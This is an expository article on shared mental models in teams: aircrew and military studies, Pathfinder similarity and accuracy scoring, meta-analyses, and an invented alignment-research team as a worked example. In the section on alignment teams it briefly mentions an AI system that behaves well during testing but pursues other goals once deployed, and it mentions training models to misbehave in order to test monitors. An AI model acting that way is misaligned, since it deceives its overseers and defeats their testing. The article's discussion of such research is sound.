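# Shared mental models in teams and what they imply for AI alignment research teams

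## What a shared mental model is

A team has a shared mental model when its members have similar knowledge of their work, including how the task is done, how the equipment behaves, who does what, and what each person is good at. Since 1990, organizational psychologists have studied whether teams perform better when their members' knowledge is similar. Most of their early evidence comes from aircrews, military units, and students in simulators. Research groups, including those that study AI safety, might also benefit from shared models, but there is much less evidence about them.

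Observers kept noticing that members of good crews coordinate with little talk, and the idea of a shared mental model began as an explanation for this. Paris, Salas and Cannon-Bowers, in *Teamwork in multi-person systems*, date the first serious studies of team processes to the 1950s and 1960s, when researchers looked mostly at military teams working under time pressure with incomplete information. The paper defines a team as two or more people with distinct roles who depend on one another to reach a common goal.

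In one of these early studies, Hemphill and Rush (1952) gave B-29 bomber crews in training a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven crewmates. Crews whose members scored higher also earned better ratings for effectiveness. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas review this study and several later ones in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*. Oser and colleagues (1989) found that the more effective tactical teams were more likely to offer information before anyone asked for it. Kleinman and Serfaty (1989) looked back at an experiment in which pairs of people defended against simulated enemy threats. When the workload rose, the partners passed resources to each other without a request or an explicit plan. Kleinman and Serfaty called this implicit coordination, in which members anticipate their teammates' actions and adjust their own to fit, without discussion.

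"Little talk" needs a qualification, because a reanalysis of transcripts from ten two-person cockpit crews found that effective and ineffective crews talked about equally often (Orasanu, 1990). They differed in what they said, with the captains of effective crews planning more and reacting less. These findings are also mostly correlations, so a crew might learn its members' jobs because it already works well together. All of these researchers inferred a shared model from what the crews knew, said or did, rather than measuring one directly.

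### The mental model of a single operator

The term "mental model" came from research on individuals. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed how engineers and cognitive scientists used it and found surprisingly few explicit definitions. They defined a person's mental model of a system as the mechanism that lets the person describe what the system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. Later writers usually cite this definition from the 1986 version of the paper. Someone who supervises an automated plant, for instance, uses such a model to estimate quantities that no gauge displays and to make sense of an unexpected reading. The model need not be tidy, and Rouse and Morris cite the psychologist Donald Norman, who described people's understanding of systems as messy, sloppy and incomplete.

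Rouse and Morris also warned that if "mental model" means everything a person knows, research on mental models can only conclude that people need to know something to do their jobs. They tried to avoid this by defining mental models by their use in describing, explaining and predicting, but conceded that the problem remained.

### From one person to a team

*Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) credits the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse with proposing the team version of a mental model in 1990. The system a crew member has to understand includes the other members, who are forming expectations of their own. If a pilot and a navigator explain events in the same way, they will tend to expect the same things to happen next, and each can act on that expectation without asking the other.

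Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse developed the proposal further in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (1993). According to Lim and Klein's summary, the paper argued that a team is most likely to be effective if its members share four models. The table illustrates each with a two-seat fighter flying low to avoid radar. The first three examples follow a case that Stout and colleagues describe, and the fourth is hypothetical.

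| Model | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | The technology the team works with | The pilot's display has a shorter range than the navigator's |
| Task | Procedures, strategies, contingencies and conditions in the environment | The aircraft must stay low and fast and reach each turning point on time |
| Team interaction | Responsibilities, norms and patterns of interaction | The navigator announces each turning point two minutes ahead |
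| Team | Teammates' knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses | The pilot knows that this navigator goes quiet when busy |

Few researchers have studied all four separately. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000) combines them into two, and most of the later work discussed here does the same. The taskwork model covers the equipment and the task. The teamwork model covers who does what, how members interact and what each can do. Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat flight simulator, and they separated the two models in their data as well as in theory.

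A drawback of this simplification is that the teamwork model now combines knowledge of roles with knowledge of particular people. When a substitute navigator joins the crew, the pilot still knows what a navigator does but has to learn what this one is like.

Other researchers divide the same knowledge by kind. Converse and Kahler (1992), whose scheme Stout and colleagues adopt, distinguish declarative knowledge (facts, rules and relationships), procedural knowledge (which steps to take and in what order) and strategic knowledge (how to apply the other two when circumstances change). In the fighter, knowing that the navigator gives the headings is declarative knowledge, and knowing when a call is due is procedural. If the aircraft misses a turning point, the crew needs strategic knowledge to decide whether it can still get back on course in time. Stout and colleagues consider strategic knowledge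 the most important kind to share in a fast-changing task. They also think that people can learn facts from lectures and manuals but acquire strategic knowledge only by taking an active part in the task.

### The situation model

A crew can know its aircraft and procedures thoroughly and still not know what is happening now. A situation model is a member's current understanding of events, built from lasting knowledge and present cues. Stout and colleagues use the term "situational awareness", which they define, following the engineer Mica Endsley, as perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen in the near future. They say this awareness requires lasting knowledge, but such knowledge does not guarantee it.

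Their example of a failure is Eastern Airlines Flight 401, which crashed into the Florida Everglades in December 1972. The crew was preoccupied with a faulty indicator light for the landing gear and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. They presumably all knew what an autopilot does, but their situation model was wrong because they thought the autopilot was still flying the aircraft.

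Stout and colleagues use the blind pass in basketball as an example of success. A guard throws the ball without looking, and a teammate is there to catch it. On their account, both players see the same pattern of cues on the court, and their common knowledge of the game shapes how they read those cues and leads each of them to the matching action. Whether or not the pass succeeds, both players learn from it, which gradually changes their lasting knowledge of the game.

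The two also change at different speeds. A crew may spend months learning its procedures, while its members' situation models can diverge within seconds if one member sees a warning that the other misses. A short remark ("we've lost the autopilot") can make the models match again, provided both members understand what it implies.

### Similar, accurate, shared

Mental models can be similar but inaccurate. Suppose two friends travelling together to a wedding both believe that it starts at three, when it starts at two. They agree on when to leave, neither has to remind the other, and they arrive together an hour late. If one of them had known the right time, their models would have been less similar and they might have argued about when to leave, but they would have had a chance of arriving on time.

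Similarity is how closely members' models match one another, and accuracy is how closely they match a reference, usually the models of experts. If every member's model matches a single reference perfectly, the members' models also match each other, but they can match each other without matching the reference. Lim and Klein quote Mathieu and colleagues on this point: "Similarity does not equal quality". According to Lim and Klein, members who share a mistaken view of the priorities may work together smoothly on secondary goals, and members who share a mistaken view of how to work together may have few disagreements but still be inefficient.

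To judge a mental model's accuracy, a researcher needs a trustworthy reference to compare it with. Lim and Klein studied 71 infantry teams in the Singapore Army and took their reference from three captains, each with at least five years of service. The captains' models were similar enough to average, though even these experts agreed less about teamwork than about taskwork.

The word "shared" is ambiguous as well. It can mean that members hold identical models, that their models overlap in part, or that the models are compatible, so that each member's expectations fit what the others actually do even where their knowledge differs. (People also share a job by dividing it up, and researchers study that kind of division of knowledge separately, as a "transactive memory system", which Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) distinguish from shared mental models.)

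Stout and colleagues favour compatibility. They point out that the pilot probably does not have to understand in detail how the navigator's radar works, but does need to know when the radar is failing to show a crucial piece of flight information, so as to supply it. In a footnote they say that members' knowledge has to be compatible enough for them to interpret and predict one another's behaviour, and they deny that overlap is what matters. This view is more plausible for any team of specialists, since making every model identical would defeat the purpose of having specialists, but it is also harder to test. The three studies that they cite as having measured shared models all measured how similar the members' knowledge was, rather than how compatible it was.

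### Construct or metaphor

Only individuals have minds, so it is unclear what a "team" mental model could be. Klimoski and Mohammed (1994) made this their central question in *Team Mental Model: Construct or Metaphor?* A construct in psychology is a property, such as intelligence, that researchers cannot observe directly but can define, measure and use to explain behaviour. A metaphor might only be a vivid way of saying that a team works well together. Klimoski and Mohammed noted renewed enthusiasm for the old notion of a group mind and thought that the concept needed critical work. They examined what team mental models contain, what form they take, what produces them and what follows from them, and argued that the construct could help to explain team performance.

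In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers often inferred that a crew had a shared model because it coordinated well, then used the shared model to explain the coordination. That reasoning is circular unless someone measures the model separately from the performance. Defenders of the idea could also easily explain away a negative result, because researchers had not yet agreed on what counts as a shared model. For example, Adelman and colleagues (1986) tried to create shared models in three-person teams of undergraduates whose task was to defend a sector of space, and these teams did no better than others. Stout and colleagues report the reply that the experiment had probably given the members only a small portion of knowledge in common, which may well be right.

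*Metaphor no more* (2010), a later review written after fifteen years of further research, holds that the shared mental model is no longer just a metaphor, as its title suggests. It covers methods of measurement and evidence on causes and outcomes. Its position is reasonable, within limits, because a researcher can now state whose knowledge was compared, on what subject and by what method. The resulting score describes how several individuals' models relate to one another, so nobody has to suppose that the team itself has a mind.

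### Action teams and research teams

Infantry sections and flight crews are action teams, which perform interdependent tasks under time pressure. The original argument for shared models fits them closely. As Lim and Klein present it, members have no time for long discussion, so they rely on existing knowledge to predict their teammates. Surgical teams are another example. *Transforming Teams of Experts into Expert Teams* (Bisbey, Traylor and Salas, 2021) describes nurses and physicians who anticipate one another's needs and know whom to turn to when a problem arises.

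Members of a committee choosing among options, or of a laboratory working on a problem for two years, can usually stop and talk, so they have less need than a pilot and a navigator to guess what a colleague is about to do. Their task may also be open-ended. Rouse and Morris contrast well-defined work, such as supervising a machine, with open-ended work, such as design, where a person's mental model has to include the definition of the problem as well as possible solutions. Two researchers with different models may therefore disagree about what problem they are trying to solve, which a pilot and a navigator seldom do.

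Shared models are still relevant to slower work. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) note that project teams also rely on similar knowledge to retrieve and share information effectively. But researchers have studied such teams less. In *Measuring shared understanding of task-specific knowledge in slower-paced, non-emergency decision-making teams*, O'Connor studied a group of United States Navy teams because, after a decade of work on shared understanding, little was known about how it develops outside emergencies.

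An alignment team, which researches how to make AI systems act as intended and avoid catastrophic harm, belongs on the research side of this contrast. Its members might deliberately train a model to misbehave and test whether a monitoring method detects it, or examine a network's internal computations to find out how it reaches an answer. An important part of their taskwork model is a threat model, an account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. If one member worries most about a system that behaves well during testing but pursues other goals once it is in use, and another worries most about people who misuse an obedient system, they will tend to favour different experiments. Some of the team's work can be checked fairly directly, since a program runs or crashes and another group can try to reproduce a result. But the team has no counterpart to Lim and Klein's three captains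 for the threat model as a whole. Experienced researchers have views on which route to catastrophe is most likely, but they have no agreed answer, so a team can compare its members' threat models with one another more easily than it can find out whether any of them is right.

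## How similarity and accuracy are measured

People with the same knowledge may describe it at different lengths and in different words, so a researcher learns little by comparing free descriptions of a job. Most researchers instead give every team member the same structured exercise and compare the answers. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) divides the work into three steps: eliciting the content of each member's model, representing its structure (how the member connects pieces of knowledge), and combining the individual models into a team score.

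### Eliciting the content

Researchers often use pairwise ratings. They list concepts from the team's work and ask each member how closely each pair is related. Lim and Klein gave their infantrymen 14 statements about taskwork and 14 about teamwork, such as "Team members trust each other", and had them rate pairs from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). Both lists included the statement that the team is highly effective, so that the ratings would also show what each soldier thought effectiveness depended on.

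Fourteen statements make 91 pairs, so each soldier gave 182 ratings. In general, *n* concepts make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is why researchers keep their lists short.

Other exercises ask for different judgements:

- In a concept map, members arrange the supplied concepts in an order or hierarchy, for example the sequence of steps in a mission.
- In a card sort, they put cards describing incidents into piles that seem to them to belong together.
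- In a causal map, they say whether more of one thing leads to more or less of another, and how strongly.
- On a rating scale, they judge each item separately, for example by its importance from 1 to 5. The answers show how much weight a member gives to each concept, but not how the member connects them.

A researcher can also draw a map without a list, using what members say in their own words. Members can then bring up concepts that the researcher would have missed, but the researcher has to interpret their words, and members who mention different concepts are hard to compare.

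### From ratings to a network

Pathfinder is a program that turns one person's pairwise ratings into a network, with the concepts as nodes and the strongest relationships as links. It treats each rating as a distance, so closely related concepts lie near each other. It keeps the direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts is shorter.

Lim and Klein illustrate this with three concepts that a person has rated. The distance from A to B is 1, from B to C is 3, and from A to C is 5. The path from A to C through B has a total distance of 4, which is less than 5, so Pathfinder drops the direct link and leaves A connected to C only through B. If the person had put A and C at a distance of 3, the direct link would have stayed. Dropping links this way is meant to remove noise and keep the essential links, although a small change in a rating can add or remove a link.

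To compare two networks, the researcher counts the links that appear in both and divides by the number of different links that appear in either:

similarity = *X* / (*T* − *X*)

Here *X* is the number of common links and *T* is the number of links in one network plus the number in the other. *T* counts each common link twice, so the formula subtracts *X* once. The score is 0 if the networks have no link in common and 1 if they are identical.

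### A worked example

The following team is invented. Ana, Ben and Chloe research AI alignment, and each has rated all 15 pairs of six concepts:

- reward errors (training that rewards the wrong behaviour)
- deception (an AI system that behaves well only while people are testing it)
- interpretability (reading a system's internal computations)
- monitoring
- misuse
- catastrophe

The table shows the links that Pathfinder kept for each of them, together with a reference network that will serve to score accuracy.

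| Link | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward errors – deception | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deception – interpretability | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Misuse – catastrophe | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deception – catastrophe | yes | | yes | |
| Interpretability – monitoring | yes | | | yes |
| Monitoring – catastrophe | | yes | | yes |
| Monitoring – misuse | | yes | | |
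| Monitoring – reward errors | | yes | | |
| Monitoring – deception | | | yes | |

Ana has 5 links and Ben has 6. They share 3, so they have 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 different links between them, and their similarity is 3/8 = 0.375. Ben and Chloe also score 0.375. Ana and Chloe share 4 of their 6 different links, so they score 0.667. The team's score is the average of the three pairs' scores, or 0.47.

The average does not show that Ana and Chloe largely agree while Ben differs from both. Real teams can be just as uneven. In one team of eight reported by Lim and Klein, the closest pair scored 0.53 and the most distant 0.08.

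Across the 71 Singaporean infantry sections, similarity averaged only 0.20 for both taskwork and teamwork. The invented team scored more than twice that, but scores are comparable only between teams that rated the same list of concepts, because a shorter list makes chance agreement more likely. Two people who each randomly picked 5 of the 15 possible links among six concepts would score about 0.2, while two random sets of 13 links among 14 concepts would score about 0.08.

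### Scoring accuracy

Accuracy uses the same formula, but compares each member's network with the reference network instead of a teammate's. Ana scores 4/6 = 0.67, Ben 4/7 = 0.57 and Chloe 3/7 = 0.43, so the team's accuracy is 0.56. Ben disagrees with his colleagues more than anyone else, yet he is closer to the reference than Chloe is.

Now suppose two other researchers, Dan and Eve, have identical networks of five links, and only one of those links is in the reference. Their similarity is 5 / (10 − 5) = 1.0, but their accuracy is 1 / (10 − 1) = 0.11. Someone who measured only similarity would give this pair the highest possible score.

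The reverse, very high accuracy with low similarity, cannot happen. With this index, the similarity of two members is never lower than the sum of their accuracy scores minus 1. If both score 0.9 for accuracy, their similarity is at least 0.8. At the scores that real teams obtain, often around 0.2, this minimum is below zero and doesn't constrain similarity, so researchers have to measure both accuracy and similarity.

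### Correlating the ratings directly

The main alternative to Pathfinder's index uses the ratings themselves. UCINET, a network analysis program, correlates the matching cells in two members' tables of ratings. The result ranges from −1, if one member's high ratings are consistently the other's low ones, to 1, if the ratings rise and fall together. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* measured similarity this way.

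Papers often call the correlation between two sets of ratings a "QAP correlation", after the quadratic assignment procedure. *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, a later comparison of methods, points out that its value is the same as that of an ordinary Pearson correlation. The procedure is needed only to test whether the result could be due to chance. A standard test would be misleading because each concept appears in several pairs, so the ratings are not independent.

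A correlation uses all the ratings, including those for pairs that Pathfinder would leave unlinked. It also ignores differences in level, so if Ben rated every pair exactly one point higher than Ana, their correlation would be perfect.

The two indices usually rank pairs of teammates in much the same order. Lim and Klein calculated both for 74 pairs of soldiers from five randomly chosen teams and found a correlation of about 0.88. The indices can still diverge for a particular pair. Two soldiers in the team of eight had a Pathfinder score of 0.16, close to the average for the whole study, but their ratings correlated at −0.10.

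### Whether the choice of measure matters

The choice of formula matters less than the choice of exercise. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 23 studies covering 1,511 groups to find out whether the results depended on the method. They looked at team process (what members do as they work, such as coordinating, planning and backing each other up) and team performance (how well the team meets its objectives). The table gives the average correlation of similarity with each outcome, corrected for unreliable measurement.

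| Exercise | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise ratings | 0.27 (6 studies) | 0.23 (9 studies) |
| Concept maps and card sorts | 0.17 (3 studies) | 0.31 (6 studies) |
| Questionnaires and rating scales | −0.05 (5 studies) | 0.39 (6 studies) |

Similarity predicted performance whichever exercise the researchers used, but it predicted process only when the exercise captured the structure of members' knowledge. The correlation with process was 0.31 in studies that used Pathfinder to represent structure and averaged 0.05 in studies that did not represent structure at all. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus infer that knowing the same things is enough to help a team perform, but that smooth teamwork also depends on organizing that knowledge in the same way.

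That interpretation rests on few studies. Only three, with 116 teams between them, related Pathfinder networks to process. The near-zero figure for questionnaires is an average of very different relationships, some clearly positive and others clearly negative. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus advise against detailed comparisons between methods until more data exist. They also left out accuracy, so the table doesn't show how best to measure it.

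*Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability* (Resick, Murase and colleagues, 2010) applied three measures to the same people, whereas a meta-analysis compares different teams doing different tasks. In the study, 56 teams of four students each acted as the council of a simulated city in the game SimCity 4, with separate officers for finance, planning, public works and social welfare. After three rounds, an earthquake struck the city. Two rounds later, the members judged the same ten decisions, such as cutting spending or building power plants, in three ways. They rated how closely each pair was related, ranked the decisions by priority, and rated the importance of each one separately.

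The three measures agreed less closely than measures of the same thing should. Similarity scores from the networks correlated at 0.42 with those from the rankings and at 0.23 with those from the importance ratings, while the rankings and the importance ratings correlated at only 0.02. For accuracy, the only appreciable correlation was between rankings and importance ratings, at 0.37. The network measure best distinguished similarity from accuracy, since its two scores correlated at 0.37, compared with more than 0.6 for each of the other measures.

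Only the network scores predicted how the teams did. Teams with more accurate networks made three crucial repairs sooner after the earthquake and ended with a larger population. Similarity alone predicted neither result, but it changed the effect of accuracy on speed. More accurate teams adapted much faster when their members' networks were dissimilar, but accuracy made almost no difference when the networks were similar. Resick and colleagues conclude that such a team needs accurate models or similar ones, but not necessarily both.

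This conclusion is weakened because members filled in the questionnaires after two rounds in the damaged city, by which time many teams had presumably made the repairs. A team may have learned how the decisions fitted together by repairing the power supply early. Rankings may also suit other tasks better, and Resick and colleagues suggest negotiation, where members have to trade one priority against another.

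*Evaluating shared mental model measures* reports a similar test with 96 pairs of students in a flight simulator. All the students judged the same eight concepts, such as finding the enemy and protecting a teammate, using concept maps, pairwise ratings and causal maps. The strongest correlation was between pairwise ratings and causal maps, with a magnitude of only 0.26. Concept maps did not correlate significantly with either.

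To check whether the scoring formulas caused the disagreement, the researchers then scored the pairwise ratings with the formula meant for causal maps and the causal maps with a correlation. Scores agreed much better when the two formulas were applied to the same exercise than when the same formula was applied to both exercises, so the disagreement came mainly from what the students had to judge. If two pilots agree on the order in which to do things but disagree about what affects what, there is more than one correct answer to how similar their models are.

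### Asking members whether they agree

A much quicker method is to ask members directly whether they think they share an understanding. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) presents a 20-item questionnaire based on earlier ones. It covers equipment, how the team does its tasks, how members interact, what each member knows and can do, and timing. Members can finish it in a few minutes. Its wording suits any kind of team, whereas the concepts for pairwise rating must come from a detailed analysis of one team's task.

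Such a questionnaire measures perceived similarity, which can be mistaken. Everyone on an alignment team might report that they understand the main risk in the same way, even though half are thinking of deception and half of misuse. Van Rensburg and colleagues acknowledge that members may falsely believe they agree and that the questionnaire does not show the structure of anyone's model. They defend measuring perceptions because members who do not realize that they agree may be unable to use that agreement. They also cite earlier research in which perceived similarity was associated with team viability, roughly a team's capacity to keep working together, and actual similarity was associated with performance. A team could use both measures to look for topics on which members believe they agree but their ratings differ.

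### What the ratings leave out

In most of these studies, the researcher chooses the concepts. Lim and Klein built their statements from the answers of five experienced soldiers, who were not the experts they later used as a reference. Even so, a member can only rate what is on the list. If Ben thought that competition between AI companies was the main source of danger, his network of six concepts would not show it.

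Relatedness ratings also don't show how one concept affects another. Suppose Ana thinks interpretability will expose deception, while Chloe thinks training a system against interpretability tools will teach it to deceive more skilfully. Both would rate interpretability and deception as highly related, so Pathfinder would link them in both networks. The index would count that link as agreement, even though the two researchers would want to run different experiments.

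A causal map would distinguish them. In the flight simulator study, students rated each effect from −3 (a large decrease) to +3 (a large increase). The researchers added up the differences between two partners' ratings and divided by the largest possible total, so 0 meant identical maps and 1 meant completely opposite ones. Causal maps take more work to collect because the effect of A on B need not equal the effect of B on A, so eight concepts need 56 causal ratings instead of 28 ratings of relatedness.

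### When the experts differ

An accuracy score also depends on the choice of experts. Lim and Klein used three captains, whose average similarity to one another was 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork, far above the soldiers' 0.20. Resick and colleagues used three members of their own research team, who discussed their differences until they agreed. Their paper lists the single consensus model as a limitation because it rules out the possibility that several different models are accurate.

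Experts do not always agree so well. *Convergence Or Divergence Of Expert Mental Models* examined instructors' models of the behaviours that make up situation awareness, and found substantial agreement across measuring techniques but less across groups of experts. If two groups have coherent but different models, averaging them may produce a reference model that nobody holds. A student who had learned one group's model perfectly would then score less than full marks.

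In *Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models* (2005), Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues compared teams' models with those of several experts. The experts' models differed, so they spoke of the "quality" of a team's models instead of their accuracy, because different routes can lead to equally good results (equifinality). In a study of 70 undergraduate teams in a flight simulator, similarity alone did not predict how well a team worked together or performed. This finding was for models of teamwork, where teams that shared high-quality models did better than teams whose models were less similar or of lower quality.

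In the invented team, accuracy scores can change a lot with the choice of expert. Suppose the reference in the table came from one senior researcher, and a second has a network identical to Chloe's. Measured against the second expert, Chloe rises from 0.43 to 1.0, Ana stays at 0.67, and Ben falls from 0.57 to 0.38. Chloe goes from least accurate to most accurate, although her model hasn't changed. One could credit each member with the better of the two scores, or report both without choosing between the experts.

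For an alignment team, reporting both is probably more honest. A team could collect networks from several experienced researchers with rival threat models and see which of them its own members resemble. Even without knowing which expert is right, it might discover that everyone it has hired thinks like the same expert, or that nobody on the team advocates one of the threat models.

Equifinality also means that different mental models can lead to equally good performance, which is harder to establish for alignment teams. In a flight simulator, a researcher can check that experts with different models all fly well. There is no such test for threat models, so a high accuracy score would show only that a team thinks like someone with a good reputation. On narrower questions that experiments can settle, a team could use the results as its reference instead of expert opinion.

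## How shared models help a team coordinate

Psychologists usually say that shared models help because members with similar knowledge of the task and of one another's jobs can predict what a teammate will need next, and so can offer help or information before being asked. On this account, the team then needs to talk less, which matters most when everyone is busy, and it performs better.

Suppose a warning light comes on in the two-seat fighter shortly before a turning point. The navigator knows the pilot now has to work through a checklist and can't also watch the clock, so the navigator gives the new heading early and takes over the radio. The pilot doesn't have to interrupt the checklist to ask. A navigator who didn't know the checklist would probably have waited for a request, which might have come after the turning point.

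*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) describes implicit coordination as the behaviour that connects what members know with how well the team performs, an idea it takes from Rico and colleagues (2008). The paper is about "team cognition", which includes both shared mental models and transactive memory systems. Much of the cumulative evidence is also about this broader category.

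### Where the chain can break

Team members with similar knowledge may still make different predictions if their situation models differ, for instance because only the pilot can see a warning light.

A team member may also predict correctly what a teammate needs and still not act. The navigator may be too busy to help, or may think that only the pilot should decide who handles the radio. Members may also hold back if they are unsure whether a teammate sees the situation as they do. Hoeft (2006) designed an experiment on this problem, in which 60 two-person teams had to exchange information to plan military reconnaissance routes. Hoeft asked whether people start to coordinate implicitly because they believe their partner shares their model, whether the models' actual similarity affects how the coordination then goes, and whether it succeeds only if their taskwork models are good. If belief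 matters in this way, two partners who wrongly think they agree might start confidently and get in each other's way.

Unrequested help sometimes gets in the way. If two members notice the same gap, both may leave their own jobs to fill it. Telling a pilot the correct heading still interrupts them if they are reading the most delicate item on the checklist.

Better coordination improves a team's performance only if poor coordination was holding it back. It won't make up for a pilot who cannot fly well, and it can make matters worse if the crew members share a mistaken plan.

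### Tests of the chain

The best-known test is *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, a flight simulator study by Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues. Pairs with more similar taskwork or teamwork models later worked together better and performed better.

The researchers then tested whether teamwork explained the difference in performance. If similar models help only by improving teamwork, then among pairs with equally good teamwork, those with more similar models should perform no better than the others. The data fit this pattern, which statisticians call full mediation.

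This supports the middle of the chain, but with only 56 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest direct effect. The researchers also measured how similar the students' models were rather than making them similar. Students who learned the simulator faster might have both developed similar models and flown better, even if the similarity didn't help them.

Zhou (2017), in *Planning and Team Shared Mental Models as Predictors of Team Collaborative Processes*, studied teams in a firefighting simulation that changed quickly and unexpectedly. Teams that planned better had more similar taskwork models, and teams with more similar taskwork models showed more backup behaviour, meaning that members used their own resources to support one another. Backup behaviour accounted for at least part of the link between similar models and performance.

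Zhou also measured teamwork models and implicit coordination, meaning the sequence and timing of members' actions, but neither is among the main findings. So the study is better evidence that similar models lead teammates to help one another than that they let teammates time their actions without talking.

In a field study of 422 air traffic controllers in 43 US Navy teams, Mathieu and colleagues found that teams with more similar taskwork models were more effective. Similar teamwork models made no difference on their own, but they were more useful in teams whose taskwork models were also similar. Perhaps teamwork similarity had no effect on its own because controllers already learn most of what they need to know about who does what from established procedures.

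In these teams, collective efficacy, members' belief that their team can do its job, mediated the link between taskwork similarity and effectiveness. Controllers who understand the work similarly may trust the team more and therefore try harder or persist longer. The belief might also be accurate, since members of a good team have reason to be confident. In either case, a study that measured only coordination would have missed the role of collective efficacy.

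### Training teams to think alike

Teams may also develop similar models because they coordinate well. Kozlowski and Ilgen (2006) argue that repeated interaction creates shared knowledge, which then guides later interaction. A correlation between similar models and good coordination can't show which came first. Researchers can get better evidence by giving some teams a procedure for building shared knowledge and comparing them with teams that did not get it.

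*Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) collects the results of several meta-analyses of team training. In one, by Salas and colleagues (2008), training correlated at 0.42 with team cognition, 0.44 with process and 0.39 with performance. If half of the teams receive training, a correlation of 0.39 means that trained teams perform about 0.85 standard deviations better than untrained ones. McEwan and colleagues (2017) included only controlled interventions, 72 in all, and found that training improved teamwork by 0.68 standard deviations on average. These are substantial effects, although both averages mix many kinds of training.

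**Cross-training** teaches team members about one another's jobs. In its lightest form, a trainer explains each position to everyone. Members may also watch a teammate work or, in the most thorough form, swap positions and practise. Marks, Sabella and colleagues tested cross-training with student teams, including in a tank simulation, in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (2002). Cross-training made members' models of how the team should interact more similar, as measured with Pathfinder. Teams with more similar models coordinated better, which helped explain their better performance.

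The experiment gives stronger evidence for the first step than for the later ones. The researchers controlled who received cross-training, so they could show that it made partners' mental models more similar, but they did not control similarity itself. Practising the pilot's job also gives a navigator a new skill, which might improve performance even if the partners' models were no more alike than before.

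**Planning** lets members compare their expectations before they have to act on them. They can go over the goal and its constraints, assign tasks, and discuss what to do if conditions change. In *Planning, shared mental models, and coordinated performance*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1999) found that teams that planned effectively had more similar models, communicated more efficiently when the workload was high, and coordinated better. How a team communicated also mattered independently when the workload rose, so teams might benefit from practicing economical communication regardless of their members' models.

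These results fit the finding from cockpit transcripts that the captains of effective crews plan more. A crew that plans well can do much of its talking early, while it still has attention to spare. However, good planning might be a sign of a good team as well as a cause of one. Neither this study nor Zhou's settles how much a weak team would gain if someone made it plan.

In **debriefs**, also called after-action reviews, team members compare what they intended in an exercise with what happened, look for the reasons, and agree on what to do next time. In guided team self-correction, a facilitator gives members an expert description of good teamwork and asks them to find good and bad examples from their own performance. Smith-Jentsch and colleagues (2008) found that teams debriefed this way developed more accurate models of teamwork and performed better than teams whose instructor went through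 events in chronological order.

According to Grote and Kozlowski, a meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) covered 915 teams and found that debriefs had an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the average team with a debrief would do better than about 79% of teams without one. But individual results varied a lot, with a standard deviation (0.83) larger than the average effect. The average also combines attitudes, knowledge, process and performance, so it doesn't show how much debriefs increase the similarity of teammates' mental models.

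A team that wants to work better has good reason to try debriefs, whether or not debriefs help by making teammates' mental models more similar. To isolate the effect of similarity, an experimenter would have to give two sets of teams equally good information and vary only whether teammates received the same version.

### How strong the relationship is

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition, covering 3,738 teams. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) updated the analysis in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, after the number of studies had nearly doubled. Niler and colleagues used the larger collection to ask which kinds of team benefit most. The table gives the average correlations from each analysis, corrected for unreliable measurement, with the number of correlations behind each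 average in brackets.

| Relationship | 2010 | 2017 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team cognition and performance | 0.38 (60) | 0.35 (107) | 0.35 (107) |
| Shared mental models and performance | 0.32 (33) | 0.39 (55) | not separated |
| Transactive memory and performance | 0.44 (26) | 0.29 (62) | not separated |
| Team cognition and process | 0.43 (37) | 0.38 (44) | not studied |

The overall estimate for performance barely changed between the 2017 and 2021 papers, but they evidently analysed almost the same data, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Both averages come from 107 correlations, covering 7,775 teams in the 2017 paper and 7,778 in the 2021 paper.

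The figures for shared mental models include accuracy as well as similarity. In the 2010 analysis, similarity alone had an average correlation of 0.30 with performance. The measure of performance made a larger difference. Shared mental models correlated at 0.42 with people's judgements of how well a team did, but only 0.26 with objective measures such as the number of targets destroyed. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that raters may be partly judging the team's cognition when they judge its performance. A supervisor who sees a crew work together smoothly may give it a good mark for that reason alone. Objective results also depend more on things a team can't control.

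### A reversal between 2010 and 2017

Transactive memory predicted performance better than shared mental models did in 2010, but the reverse was true in 2017. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that this is because teams have become more specialized and more widely distributed, and such teams may depend more on a common understanding of the problem.

The change is large enough to warrant some caution. If the original studies kept their original coding and each study is weighted by its number of teams, the newer studies would have to average about 0.45 for shared mental models and 0.19 for transactive memory, almost the opposite of the older ones. Work may have changed that much in a few years, but differences in which teams researchers studied, or in how they classified the measures, could have the same effect. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, with 55 correlations for shared mental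 models and 62 for transactive memory in the table but the reverse in the text. It is safer to conclude that both kinds of team cognition predict performance than to rank them.

### What a correlation of 0.35 means

With a correlation of 0.35, differences in team cognition statistically account for about 12% of the variance in performance between teams, because the proportion of variance explained is the square of the correlation. The remaining 88% is associated with other factors, including members' ability, the team's resources and luck.

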